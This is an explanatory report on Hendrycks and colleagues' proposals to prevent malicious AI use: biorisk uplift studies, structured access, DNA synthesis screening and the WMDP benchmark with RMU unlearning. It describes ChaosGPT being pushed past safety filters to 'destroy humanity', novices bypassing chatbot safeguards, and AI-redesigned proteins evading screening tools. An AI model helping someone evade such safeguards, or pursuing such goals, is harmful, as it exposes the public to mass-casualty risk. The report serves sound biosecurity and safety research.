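# Proposals by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for preventing the malicious use of AI

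## The misuse these proposals are meant to prevent

Dan Hendrycks is an American machine-learning researcher who runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Since 2023 he and various co-authors have proposed ways to stop people from using artificial intelligence (AI) to build weapons or cause other mass harm. Most of the proposals appear in four texts. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, described the dangers for general readers and gave a first list of remedies. The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* followed in 2024, as did a paper on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice test of knowledge closely related to biological, cyber and chemical weapons work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) deals with rivalry between states. Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former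 head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

Malicious use, in these texts, means that a person, group, company or state intentionally uses AI to cause large-scale harm. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as one of four sources of catastrophic risk, distinguished from the others by intent. The other three are an AI race, in which competitive pressure can push companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems even though nobody gains from the result; organizational risks, which are accidents arising from complicated systems and the organizations that build them; and rogue AIs, which are systems that escape human control. These categories overlap, since a terrorist can end up with a model stolen from a careless company, and someone can release a rogue AI on purpose. A month after OpenAI released GPT-4, the makers of a project called ChaosGPT bypassed the model's safety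 filters and instructed it to "destroy humanity". It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some tweets. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the episode as malicious use because people chose the goal.

Weaponization, meaning the use of AI to make a weapon or as one, is narrower than malicious use. Hendrycks and Mazeika named it as a hazard in 2022, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. The 2023 text uses the word for military uses of AI, which it discusses under the AI race. It classes a terrorist's use of AI to make a pathogen as malicious use, along with propaganda and mass surveillance, which don't require a weapon.

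This report uses several machine-learning terms. A language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions or write code. Its weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can use it to remove those refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a forbidden answer out of a model without changing the weights. With application programming interface (API) access, customers send requests to a model on the provider's own computers, where the provider can filter them, log them or cut the customer off. With open weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

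### The argument, premise by premise

Hendrycks and colleagues begin with the Tokyo subway attack of 20 March 1995, when members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent in the hope of bringing about the end of the world. They give the toll as 13 dead and 5,800 seriously injured. Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives 14 dead and 50 severely injured, so the larger injury figure probably includes everyone who fell ill. The cult had a motive and a working poison, but the biosecurity researcher David Manheim told Transformer that it didn't know where or how to release the poison, and that a competent attack could have killed hundreds of people or more. Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned that AI could help people who want to cause mass harm succeed.

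The first premise is that AI lets more people create dangerous pathogens. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues cited an estimate that about 30,000 people had the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens, whereas a few decades earlier only a handful of top scientists could synthesize a virus. They also wrote that the cost of gene synthesis was halving about every 15 months. They argued that AI assistants would enable people without the training to create pathogens, and that the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access.

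If *N* people are capable of an attack and each has a yearly probability *q* of carrying one out, the expected number of attacks per year is *N* × *q*. As an illustration, if *q* is one in a million, 30,000 capable people would produce an expected 0.03 attacks a year, or one in about 33 years, and three million would produce three a year.

The assumption that *q* stays constant as *N* grows is weak. American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. So *q* must be tiny among specialists, but nobody knows what it is among newcomers. Long training may weed out the people most drawn to violence, which would make the proportional rule understate the danger. But beginners with a chatbot may fail far more often than virologists,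 so the rule could also overstate it.

The second premise is that attackers have the advantage in biology. A contagious pathogen copies itself, while people have to design, make and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection and sequencing. The premise is strong for agents that spread from person to person, but much weaker for a nerve agent or anthrax. It also depends on the state of public health, so better defences would weaken it.

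The third premise is that a single actor is enough to cause harm, whether through malice or poor judgment. If many groups have a dangerous technology, the least cautious one determines the outcome. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a research team that publishes a biological AI model in the hope of saving lives. Even if most of its peers think this unwise, the team can go ahead without them, and nobody can reverse the release if the team has misjudged. Raising the average level of caution therefore does little, so Hendrycks and colleagues focus on limiting who has access.

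### Does AI help people who could not do it before?

The argument depends on its first premise, and in 2024 the evidence for that premise was thin. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the public studies and called them "nascent". In the earliest, students without scientific training got worrying answers from chatbots, but the experimenters had no comparison group with only the internet. The RAND Corporation made that comparison with 45 participants, who planned an attack with or without a language model, and the two sets of plans scored about the same. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people and found no statistically significant benefit either. Peppin and colleagues also objected that an attacker who has the information still needs materials, a laboratory, practical skill and a means of release. They cited the same estimate of 30,000 capable people,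 but as evidence that the barriers are high.

Those null results concern 2023 models and plans on paper. In April 2025, researchers mainly from the Center for AI Safety and the pandemic-prevention nonprofit SecureBio published the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical know-how that chatbots supposedly lacked. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote over 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions blind. The team removed any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web, along with some material it judged too hazardous, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

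Virologists who answered only questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had faced. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. The human score is low partly because of the format. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that a respondent has to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. The answer key is also a consensus of several experts. SecureBio concludes that individual virologists are worse than expected at matching this consensus and that models are surprisingly good at it.

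Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models and found that the top score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold between the models of late 2022 and those of April 2025. Open-weight models have also improved. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that one of them scored roughly as well as the human experts. OpenAI, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), reported that every model it tested beat the average human score of 40% on a related SecureBio set, but that every model scored below the median expert on a different test, which involved repairing faulty laboratory protocols.

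In *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott conclude from the virology scores that publicly available models raise biological risk "by orders of magnitude". They compare the few hundred virologists from the top programmes with the hundreds of millions of people who can use a chatbot. The comparison supports their conclusion only if an ordinary user can get expert advice from the model and then carry it out in the lab.

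Two studies from February 2026 examined these two steps. Zhang and colleagues studied the first by giving novices hard biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards to information that has both beneficial and harmful uses. The groups were small, with 10 people for the written tasks and 47 for the programming tasks, but an effect this large is hard to attribute to chance.

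Results in the laboratory were different. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to work in a laboratory for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the day, whose safety filters were off. The tasks modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). People with models got further through the intermediate steps, and more of them kept cells alive (68.8% against 55.3%). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

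The trial could have missed a real benefit from using models, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a modest benefit or none, but not with a fourfold benefit like the one on the computer tasks. Participants also had a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to assemble.

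Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, worked with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND to find out why the beginners in the 2025 trial failed, using the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, the original coding counted 56 people with models as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which seemed to show that most failed at the manual step. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the manual step could therefore be as high as 41%, and bad advice from the models accounted for part of the failure. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory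 skills. SecureBio has campaigned for tighter access, and 41% is an upper limit, but the reanalysis does make the 2025 trial less reassuring.

Trials of newer models have started. In an exercise for Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices were given one of two models and five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The exercise was too small for statistical significance and involved no laboratory work, but the company is running early laboratory trials.

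Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, judge that AI gives real help, but mostly with digital tasks, and that a lone amateur is still held back by the physical work, whereas an organized group can pool skills and equipment. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about sophisticated actors than about novices. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases of risky biology research with its Claude chatbot, and the users were scientists, according to Gounder (2026) in *Anthropic report*. This evidence supports a weaker form of the first premise than the head count does. AI has increased the number of people who can plan and troubleshoot, probably by a lot. It is unsettled how much AI has increased the number who can produce a weapon, and people with some training are likely to gain that ability first.

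### Bottom-up and top-down misuse

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "bottom-up" misuse of AI, by individuals and small groups, from "top-down" misuse, by governments and companies. Because they worry about both, they resist tightly restricting access to the technology, which would be the obvious policy if terrorists were the only concern. With AI, a regime could watch a whole population without needing millions of willing officials, and it might outlast the death of its dictator, which is when many such regimes have fallen. A company could use AI to manipulate customers and drown out voters.

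Measures against one kind of misuse can make the other more likely. A government that fears home-made pathogens can use that fear to justify putting everyone under surveillance and reserving AI for a trusted few, who would then have the means to entrench themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore seek a balance in both who gets access and how much governments may monitor. In their ideal outcome, the most dangerous systems either do not exist or are controlled by a democratically accountable body, and governments monitor only as much as is needed to make the risk negligible, though the proposals include no test for how much that is.

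### The 2023 list

Under malicious use, Hendrycks and colleagues make four suggestions:

- Biosecurity. Developers should put AI systems with biological capabilities under closer scrutiny and access controls, and take dangerous biological knowledge out of general-purpose models. Wastewater monitoring, far-range ultraviolet light and better protective equipment would help against any outbreak, with or without AI.
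- Restricted access. Providers should offer dangerous capabilities only through controlled cloud services and after checking who the customer is, and governments could limit access to computing power. Before releasing a model openly, its developer should have to show that the risk of catastrophe is minimal.
- Technical research on adversarially robust anomaly detection. This means tools that spot unusual behaviour on a platform, such as a new disinformation campaign, and go on working when the people behind it try to hide.
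- Legal liability for developers of general-purpose AIs. Companies should answer for the harm their systems do, for example under strict liability, which applies whether or not they were careless.

The first three proposals bear mostly on bottom-up misuse. Checks and balances on those who control AI appear only in the description of the ideal outcome, without a measure to bring them about. International coordination is missing from the list because Hendrycks and colleagues place it under the AI race. The 2024 textbook keeps the hazards in its first chapter but drops the "Suggestions" sections and moves the policy tools to a chapter on governance.

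## Restricting access to dangerous models and biological materials

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend restricting access to models, following an idea from Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at the University of Oxford. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers let people interact with a model under controls instead of giving them a copy. The controls should stop people from using the model harmfully and from getting around the limits by altering the model or building their own version.

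Shevlane points out that a trained model is both a file and a tool. Anyone who holds the file can copy and change it, but people who send requests to the provider's computers can use the tool without holding the file. Publishing only part of the file doesn't separate use from possession in this way. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because they worried about offensive output. Users couldn't run the chatbot without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction.

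### Who gets which model

Hendrycks and his co-authors favour having the provider keep the model's weights on its own computers and give customers access through an API. Ordinary customers get a limited model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) suggest in *The WMDP Benchmark* that it be made by machine unlearning, which removes chosen knowledge from a trained model and keeps the rest. Customers can still fine-tune this model, since the provider can remove the dangerous knowledge again before deploying the result. Approved customers, such as virologists and security testers, get the full model under strict rules.

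The provider needs know-your-customer screening, a practice best known from banking, to decide whom to approve. Li and colleagues describe it as verifying a customer's identity and intentions. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that providers keep safeguards on for new anonymous accounts but be allowed to lift them for enterprise customers. A provider could also cut off anyone who attempts a jailbreak until they pass the identity check again.

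An enterprise account is weak evidence of a user's good intentions, because one contract can cover thousands of employees. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gives stricter guidance to makers of DNA-synthesis machines. It advises them to verify both the individual buyer and the buyer's institution, and to check that the institution will help prevent anyone else from accessing the machine.

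OpenAI ran an early form of structured access with GPT-3 in 2020. According to Shevlane, it treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam) and judged the rest case by case. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI later let outside testers use versions of GPT-4 with fewer guardrails, including for experiments on biological misuse. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Anthropic evidently did not think that keeping the weights in-house was enough to make general release acceptable.

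### The same question from two people

A vaccine researcher and an extremist could ask a chatbot, in the same words, why a virus isn't growing in their cell culture.

A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can judge only the text of a request, so it must treat the extremist and the researcher alike. It can't give the researcher useful advice without also helping the extremist. Refusal works better for requests that almost nobody has a good reason to make, such as how to infect a crowd. Even then, it works only if users can't bypass the safeguard, and most of the novices whom Zhang and colleagues studied reported getting past safeguards with little difficulty.

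An identity check gives the provider information that a user's question doesn't contain. A researcher who can show a university post and a record of publications gets the full model, while an extremist with a throwaway account gets the limited one. But the provider still has to infer people's intentions from who they are and where they work, so an extremist with a laboratory job would pass. The users in Anthropic's cases of risky biology research were scientists, the group in which screening is least able to distinguish dangerous users from legitimate ones. Screening may also wrongly reject a retired virologist, or a student at a university the provider has never heard of.

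A provider can monitor the whole history of an account. Over several weeks, the researcher's questions should fit a vaccine project, while the extremist's may turn towards obtaining restricted materials or avoiding attention. The provider can close the account or alert the authorities at that point, but its model will already have answered some questions. A careful user can also spread the questions over several accounts or companies' models.

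*Superintelligence Strategy* compares such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. The layers work well against an amateur, but they tend to fail together against a trained virologist with a respectable employer, who passes the identity check, receives a model that doesn't refuse, and leaves a record that looks like ordinary work.

### Anomaly detection that resists evasion

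The Overview calls for anomaly detection on the assumption that some misuse will get through. It gives disinformation as its example, but the technique also applies to a chatbot's logs.

Monitoring is hard because real attackers are rare. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations about biology a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector catches 90% of the malicious ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It will raise about 10,000 alerts a day, of which nine are real. Staff can't investigate that many properly, and closing every flagged account would shut out many honest users. Identity checks deter some attackers and also make monitoring more practical, because only a small group of vetted customers then has access to the full model.

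Hendrycks and colleagues also want the detector to resist evasion. A detector trained on past misuse may miss someone who has studied what it flags. Li and colleagues point out that progress in anomaly detection could also help attackers learn to make their activity look normal. The Overview proposes evasion-resistant detection as a research direction and doesn't describe a method that already achieves it.

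### Conditions for releasing weights

None of these controls works once a model's weights are published, so the Overview would require developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophic harm before releasing it openly. Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers shouldn't use this rule as an excuse to hide harmless and useful information, such as what the training data contained, which outsiders need in order to check for bias or copyright problems.

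Testing the model as published would not be enough, because anyone can fine-tune away its refusals. The developer would have to test the model without them and after further training on dangerous material. Removing the dangerous knowledge before release doesn't solve the problem either, because malicious users can easily put it back, according to Li and colleagues. Even a thorough test measures only the risk at release, and people will still have the weights when better tools for using them arrive.

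The Overview doesn't define "minimal" or specify who would judge it. *Superintelligence Strategy* more specifically proposes an international agreement, modelled on the Biological Weapons Convention, against releasing the weights of any AI equivalent to an expert virologist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think publicly releasing such weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely than states to make bioweapons.

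By one measure, some open-weight models are already expert-level: they match or beat human experts on virology questions. OpenAI's, however, fell short at repairing laboratory protocols. Negotiators would have to agree on what "expert-level" means before they could ban such models.

Such models also complicate the demand for proof, because a developer can argue that its release adds little to what people can already download. If regulators accept this argument, each release makes the next one easier to justify. If they reject it, they may block a useful model without depriving an attacker of much.

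### Power, research and rival models

Critics of structured access worry that it gives AI companies power over everyone else, and companies that sell access have a commercial interest in who gets it. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as the law bans shops from selling alcohol to children. He also questions whether open release spreads power at all. It lets people use a model freely but gives them no say in how others use it, and those who gain most may already be powerful, as when employers monitor staff with surveillance software that the staff can't use on them.

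These replies don't remove the danger of top-down misuse. The 2024 textbook acknowledges that under structured access, whoever controls the model decides who may use or modify it, and for what. A government that sets the rules could abuse them too. The textbook presents structured access as one way to balance the risks of bottom-up and top-down misuse. It also warns that if security is poor, every model is in effect open, because somebody will leak or steal it. The Overview's fictional bioterrorism story depends on this weakness. A company releases a biological model to approved researchers, and within weeks the whole model is on the internet.

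The textbook recommends deciding how much to restrict by comparing the number and severity of likely misuses with the number and value of good uses. It notes that limits on what a user may do are usually more precise than limits on what a model can do. Broader restrictions may still make sense where narrow ones fail, where the harm would be extreme, or where a capability is much more useful for harm than for good. These criteria make detailed help with making a pandemic virus a strong candidate for restriction, but not most programming help.

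Restriction also hinders research, since scientists often want to change a model or look inside it. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send an analysis tool to the provider, which would run it on the model and return the results. Providers could also allow supervised fine-tuning and give trusted researchers deeper access. Small laboratories may be unable to afford the computers needed to host a model this way, so he proposes a shared service that would host models for many developers and make consistent decisions about access. Researchers would still need permission, which is a problem when their work might embarrass the provider.

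The most serious difficulty is that comparable open models are available elsewhere. An extremist whom one company turns away can download a model from another, and no provider will see the questions. Li and colleagues concede that their work does not address the risk if open models become about as capable as closed ones. Without an international agreement, controls on the leading closed models mainly delay misuse, and the length of the delay depends on how far behind the open models are.

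### Screening orders for DNA

An attacker who gets advice from a model still needs biological material. Many laboratories buy DNA by sending a sequence to a company that makes it chemically. Shevlane uses this as a precedent for structured access, because the customer gets the DNA while the company keeps the machine and can check the order.

Li and colleagues name universal screening of synthetic DNA orders as a way to reduce malicious use. They also want to close gaps in the US rules on possessing dangerous pathogens and to improve oversight of automated and contract laboratories. Hendrycks and colleagues don't list DNA screening among their suggestions in the Overview, which mentions it only to say that new machines could avoid it.

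Interest in screening goes back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private organizations developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The software compares an order with known sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier checks who the customer is and whether the order has a legitimate purpose. If the supplier is still worried, it can refuse the order and report it.

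Benchtop synthesizers weaken this system because they print DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the sequence. One remedy is to control the sale of these machines and track any later transfers. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also tells manufacturers to sell the special chemicals their machines need only to legitimate users. Another is to build screening software into the machine, so that it won't print until the software has approved the job.

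AI creates a different problem for the screening software. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and quite different chains can fold into similar shapes and do the same job. Software that looks for resemblance to known sequences can therefore miss a redesigned version of a dangerous protein. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested this on tools that DNA suppliers use in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). According to the German news site heise online, they used open-source AI to generate over 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and ran them through four commercial screening systems. Thousands went undetected, according to Microsoft's summary.

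The team then worked with the makers of the tools to patch them. The trade publication GlobalSpec reports that the patched tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. The variants were computer predictions, so it is unclear how many would work as proteins. In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Horvitz (2026) reports tests of four patched tools on redesigned sequences cut into fragments. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, the letters of the genetic code, and the other two improved after an upgrade.

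Both studies began with proteins already known to be dangerous. An outside expert told the Science Media Centre that predicting new dangerous proteins remains a significant challenge. For now, this difficulty matters more to sophisticated attackers than to amateurs, who would have little reason to invent a new toxin.

Even good screening software can't stop dangerous orders at a company that doesn't use it. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the suppliers that screen, and an attacker picks a supplier at random, screening would catch about 72% of dangerous orders (0.8 × 0.9) and miss 28%. An attacker who knew which companies were lax would succeed much more often. Monrad and colleagues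 therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

### The law on screening

The United States first made screening a condition of federal research funding in April 2024. Its framework required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed its rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026. The table draws on the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's 2025 guidance for suppliers and two accounts of the new policy, NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis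 Screening*. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What suppliers screen | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with a change due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 or more nucleotides |
| Proof of compliance | Mainly the supplier's own declaration | NIST sets standards and verifies the screeners |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | The machine must also refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited offline use |
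| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report them directly to authorities such as the FBI |

Suppliers must also verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

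The 2026 policy is a clear improvement but still far from the universal screening Li and colleagues asked for. NTI points out that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and an extremist's purchases are unlikely to be federally funded. A later administration can also revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on available funding.

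Wang (王, 2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays further criticism from experts who spoke to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a co-author of the WMDP paper, welcomed the policy but warned that an attacker could split an order into pieces below the 50-nucleotide threshold and spread them over several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines. It encourages manufacturers to accept trade-ins or buy back old machines, but doesn't require this.

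Congress could close the main gap by requiring every supplier to screen orders, and both chambers have bipartisan bills on screening. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for a legal requirement to screen, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed it. They have a commercial reason to want a common rule, since firms that screen now compete with firms that avoid the expense.

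The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology measure, according to the advocacy group ARI (2026). The Commission proposes EU laws but cannot enact them alone, so this step did not by itself bind suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the EU and New Zealand, and argues that American rules could spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the US market. That incentive is weaker for suppliers with no American customers.

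### Defences against any outbreak

Gronvall also told *Science* that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate.

The general measures in the Overview follow the same reasoning. Monitoring wastewater for traces of pathogens can reveal an outbreak before many patients have taken a test. Far-range ultraviolet light can inactivate germs in the air of occupied rooms, and better masks and other protective equipment let essential workers keep working during an outbreak. None of these measures requires identifying the attacker or the model the attacker used. They also slow a contagious pathogen's spread while scientists develop a vaccine, which reduces the advantage it gives an attacker.

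Hendrycks and colleagues would combine access restrictions with closer scrutiny of biological AI. They also suggest using AI to improve biological monitoring, but cautiously, because attackers might use the same tools. US policy has moved some way in this direction. A July 2026 White House policy on high-risk life-science research calls for monitoring AI dangers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

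*Superintelligence Strategy* treats restrictions on access as a way to give governments time to build defences, such as stockpiles of protective equipment and more resilient critical infrastructure. Defences against pathogens like wastewater monitoring and ultraviolet light would not help against a nerve agent or a cyberattack, so protection from those depends more on controlling the models and materials.

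## Removing hazardous knowledge from models

Besides using access controls to limit who can use a dangerous model, developers could try to make the model itself less dangerous. In 2023 Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that developers either take biological data out of the training set of a general-purpose system or "excise biological capabilities" from the finished system, but didn't explain how. In 2024 Li and colleagues, with Hendrycks as one of two senior authors, tried the second approach.

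Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a more robust safeguard than refusal training, which leaves hazardous knowledge in the model for a jailbreak to extract. If the knowledge is missing, a successful jailbreak gains the attacker little. But researchers had no public way to measure such knowledge, because AI companies kept their tests private and limited them to a few specific scenarios. The team therefore built a test first, then used it to develop a removal method.

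### The WMDP test

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The set cost over $200,000 to produce.

The writers worked from threat models, which describe the stages an attacker must complete. In biology these run from planning through design, construction and testing to release. In cybersecurity an attacker gathers information about the target, finds a weakness and writes code to exploit it, breaks in, and keeps control undetected. Over 60% of the cyber questions concern finding and exploiting weaknesses. That stage usually takes the most skill, but much less skilled people can use the result once somebody has packaged it as a tool.

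A public test of weapons knowledge could help attackers, so the questions cover closely related knowledge instead. For example, expert-level virology is a precursor to work on biological weapons, and a model that lacks it probably also lacks much of the knowledge needed for that work. Experts flagged sensitive questions for removal, two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set for compliance with US export controls.

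The team kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. A model's score on them was close to its score on the public questions, before and after unlearning. This supports using WMDP as a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge, although both sets were written through the same process.

Li and colleagues treat a low score as more informative than a high one. A model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one that scores high may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

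### How RMU works

The removal method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an activation, and passes this to the next layer. RMU fine-tunes the model to make its activations useless on hazardous text while leaving them unchanged on ordinary text.

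The method requires two collections of text: a "forget" set of biology papers and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub, and a "retain" set of ordinary Wikipedia text. Li and colleagues didn't train on the WMDP questions because they wanted to remove a whole field of knowledge, not just the answers to a test. However, the biology papers include those the question writers used, which makes the test easier to pass than one drawn from unrelated sources.

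Before training starts, RMU picks a random vector *u* of length 1 and multiplies it by a number *c*. The result, *c*·*u*, stays fixed as the target for activations on hazardous text. Write new(*t*) for the activation of the model in training at token *t*, and old(*t*) for that of an untouched copy. Training then tries to minimize a total made of two parts:

forget loss = average of ‖new(*t*) − *c*·*u*‖² over hazardous text

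retain loss = average of ‖new(*t*) − old(*t*)‖² over ordinary text

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so each part is an average squared distance. The number *α* (alpha) sets how heavily RMU penalizes changes on ordinary text.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Let *u* be (0.6, 0.8) and *c* be 10, so the target is (6, 8). If the model's activation on a hazardous token is (1, 0), the forget loss is (1 − 6)² + (0 − 8)² = 25 + 64 = 89. If a slight drift in activations on ordinary text gives a retain loss of 0.01, and *α* is 100, the total loss is 89 + 100 × 0.01 = 90.

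Training could move the hazardous activation to (5, 7), which cuts the forget loss to 2. If the retain loss stays at 0.01, the total falls to 3. But if the same change pushes the retain loss up to 1, the total rises to 102. Training can therefore lower the total only through changes that have little effect on how the model processes ordinary text.

In the real experiments *α* was between 350 and 1,600, and *c* was 6.5 for one model and 300 for the other two. Li and colleagues measured the loss at a single layer and changed only that layer and the two before it, which saves memory on large models.

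Hendrycks and colleagues first released a method called CUT, which was more complicated than RMU. It steered activations on hazardous text in a direction meant to resemble a novice's. Further experiments showed that the direction hardly mattered and that CUT worked because it made the activations much larger. RMU keeps the large activations but uses a random direction. When text looks hazardous, it sends the later layers a strong, meaningless signal that they can't do much with, rather than finding and deleting individual facts.

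### What RMU removed, and what else it damaged

Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity in three open-weight models. They didn't apply it to chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. MMLU, which Hendrycks and others published in 2020, tests general knowledge across 57 subjects. Every test in the table, including MMLU, has four options per question, so random guessing scores 25%.

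| Score before → after RMU (%) | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

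RMU cut Zephyr's biology score from 38.7 points above chance to 6.2, removing about 84% of its margin over chance. Three older unlearning methods did much worse on the same model. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, only reduced the biology score to 43.8%, and it also lowered the model's general knowledge score by seven points.

The 84% is a share of the score, not of the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. A model that had lost only its knowledge of virology could still use clues like that. Zephyr's 31.2% is well below 46%, which suggests that RMU also disrupted the model's ability to handle the questions at all.

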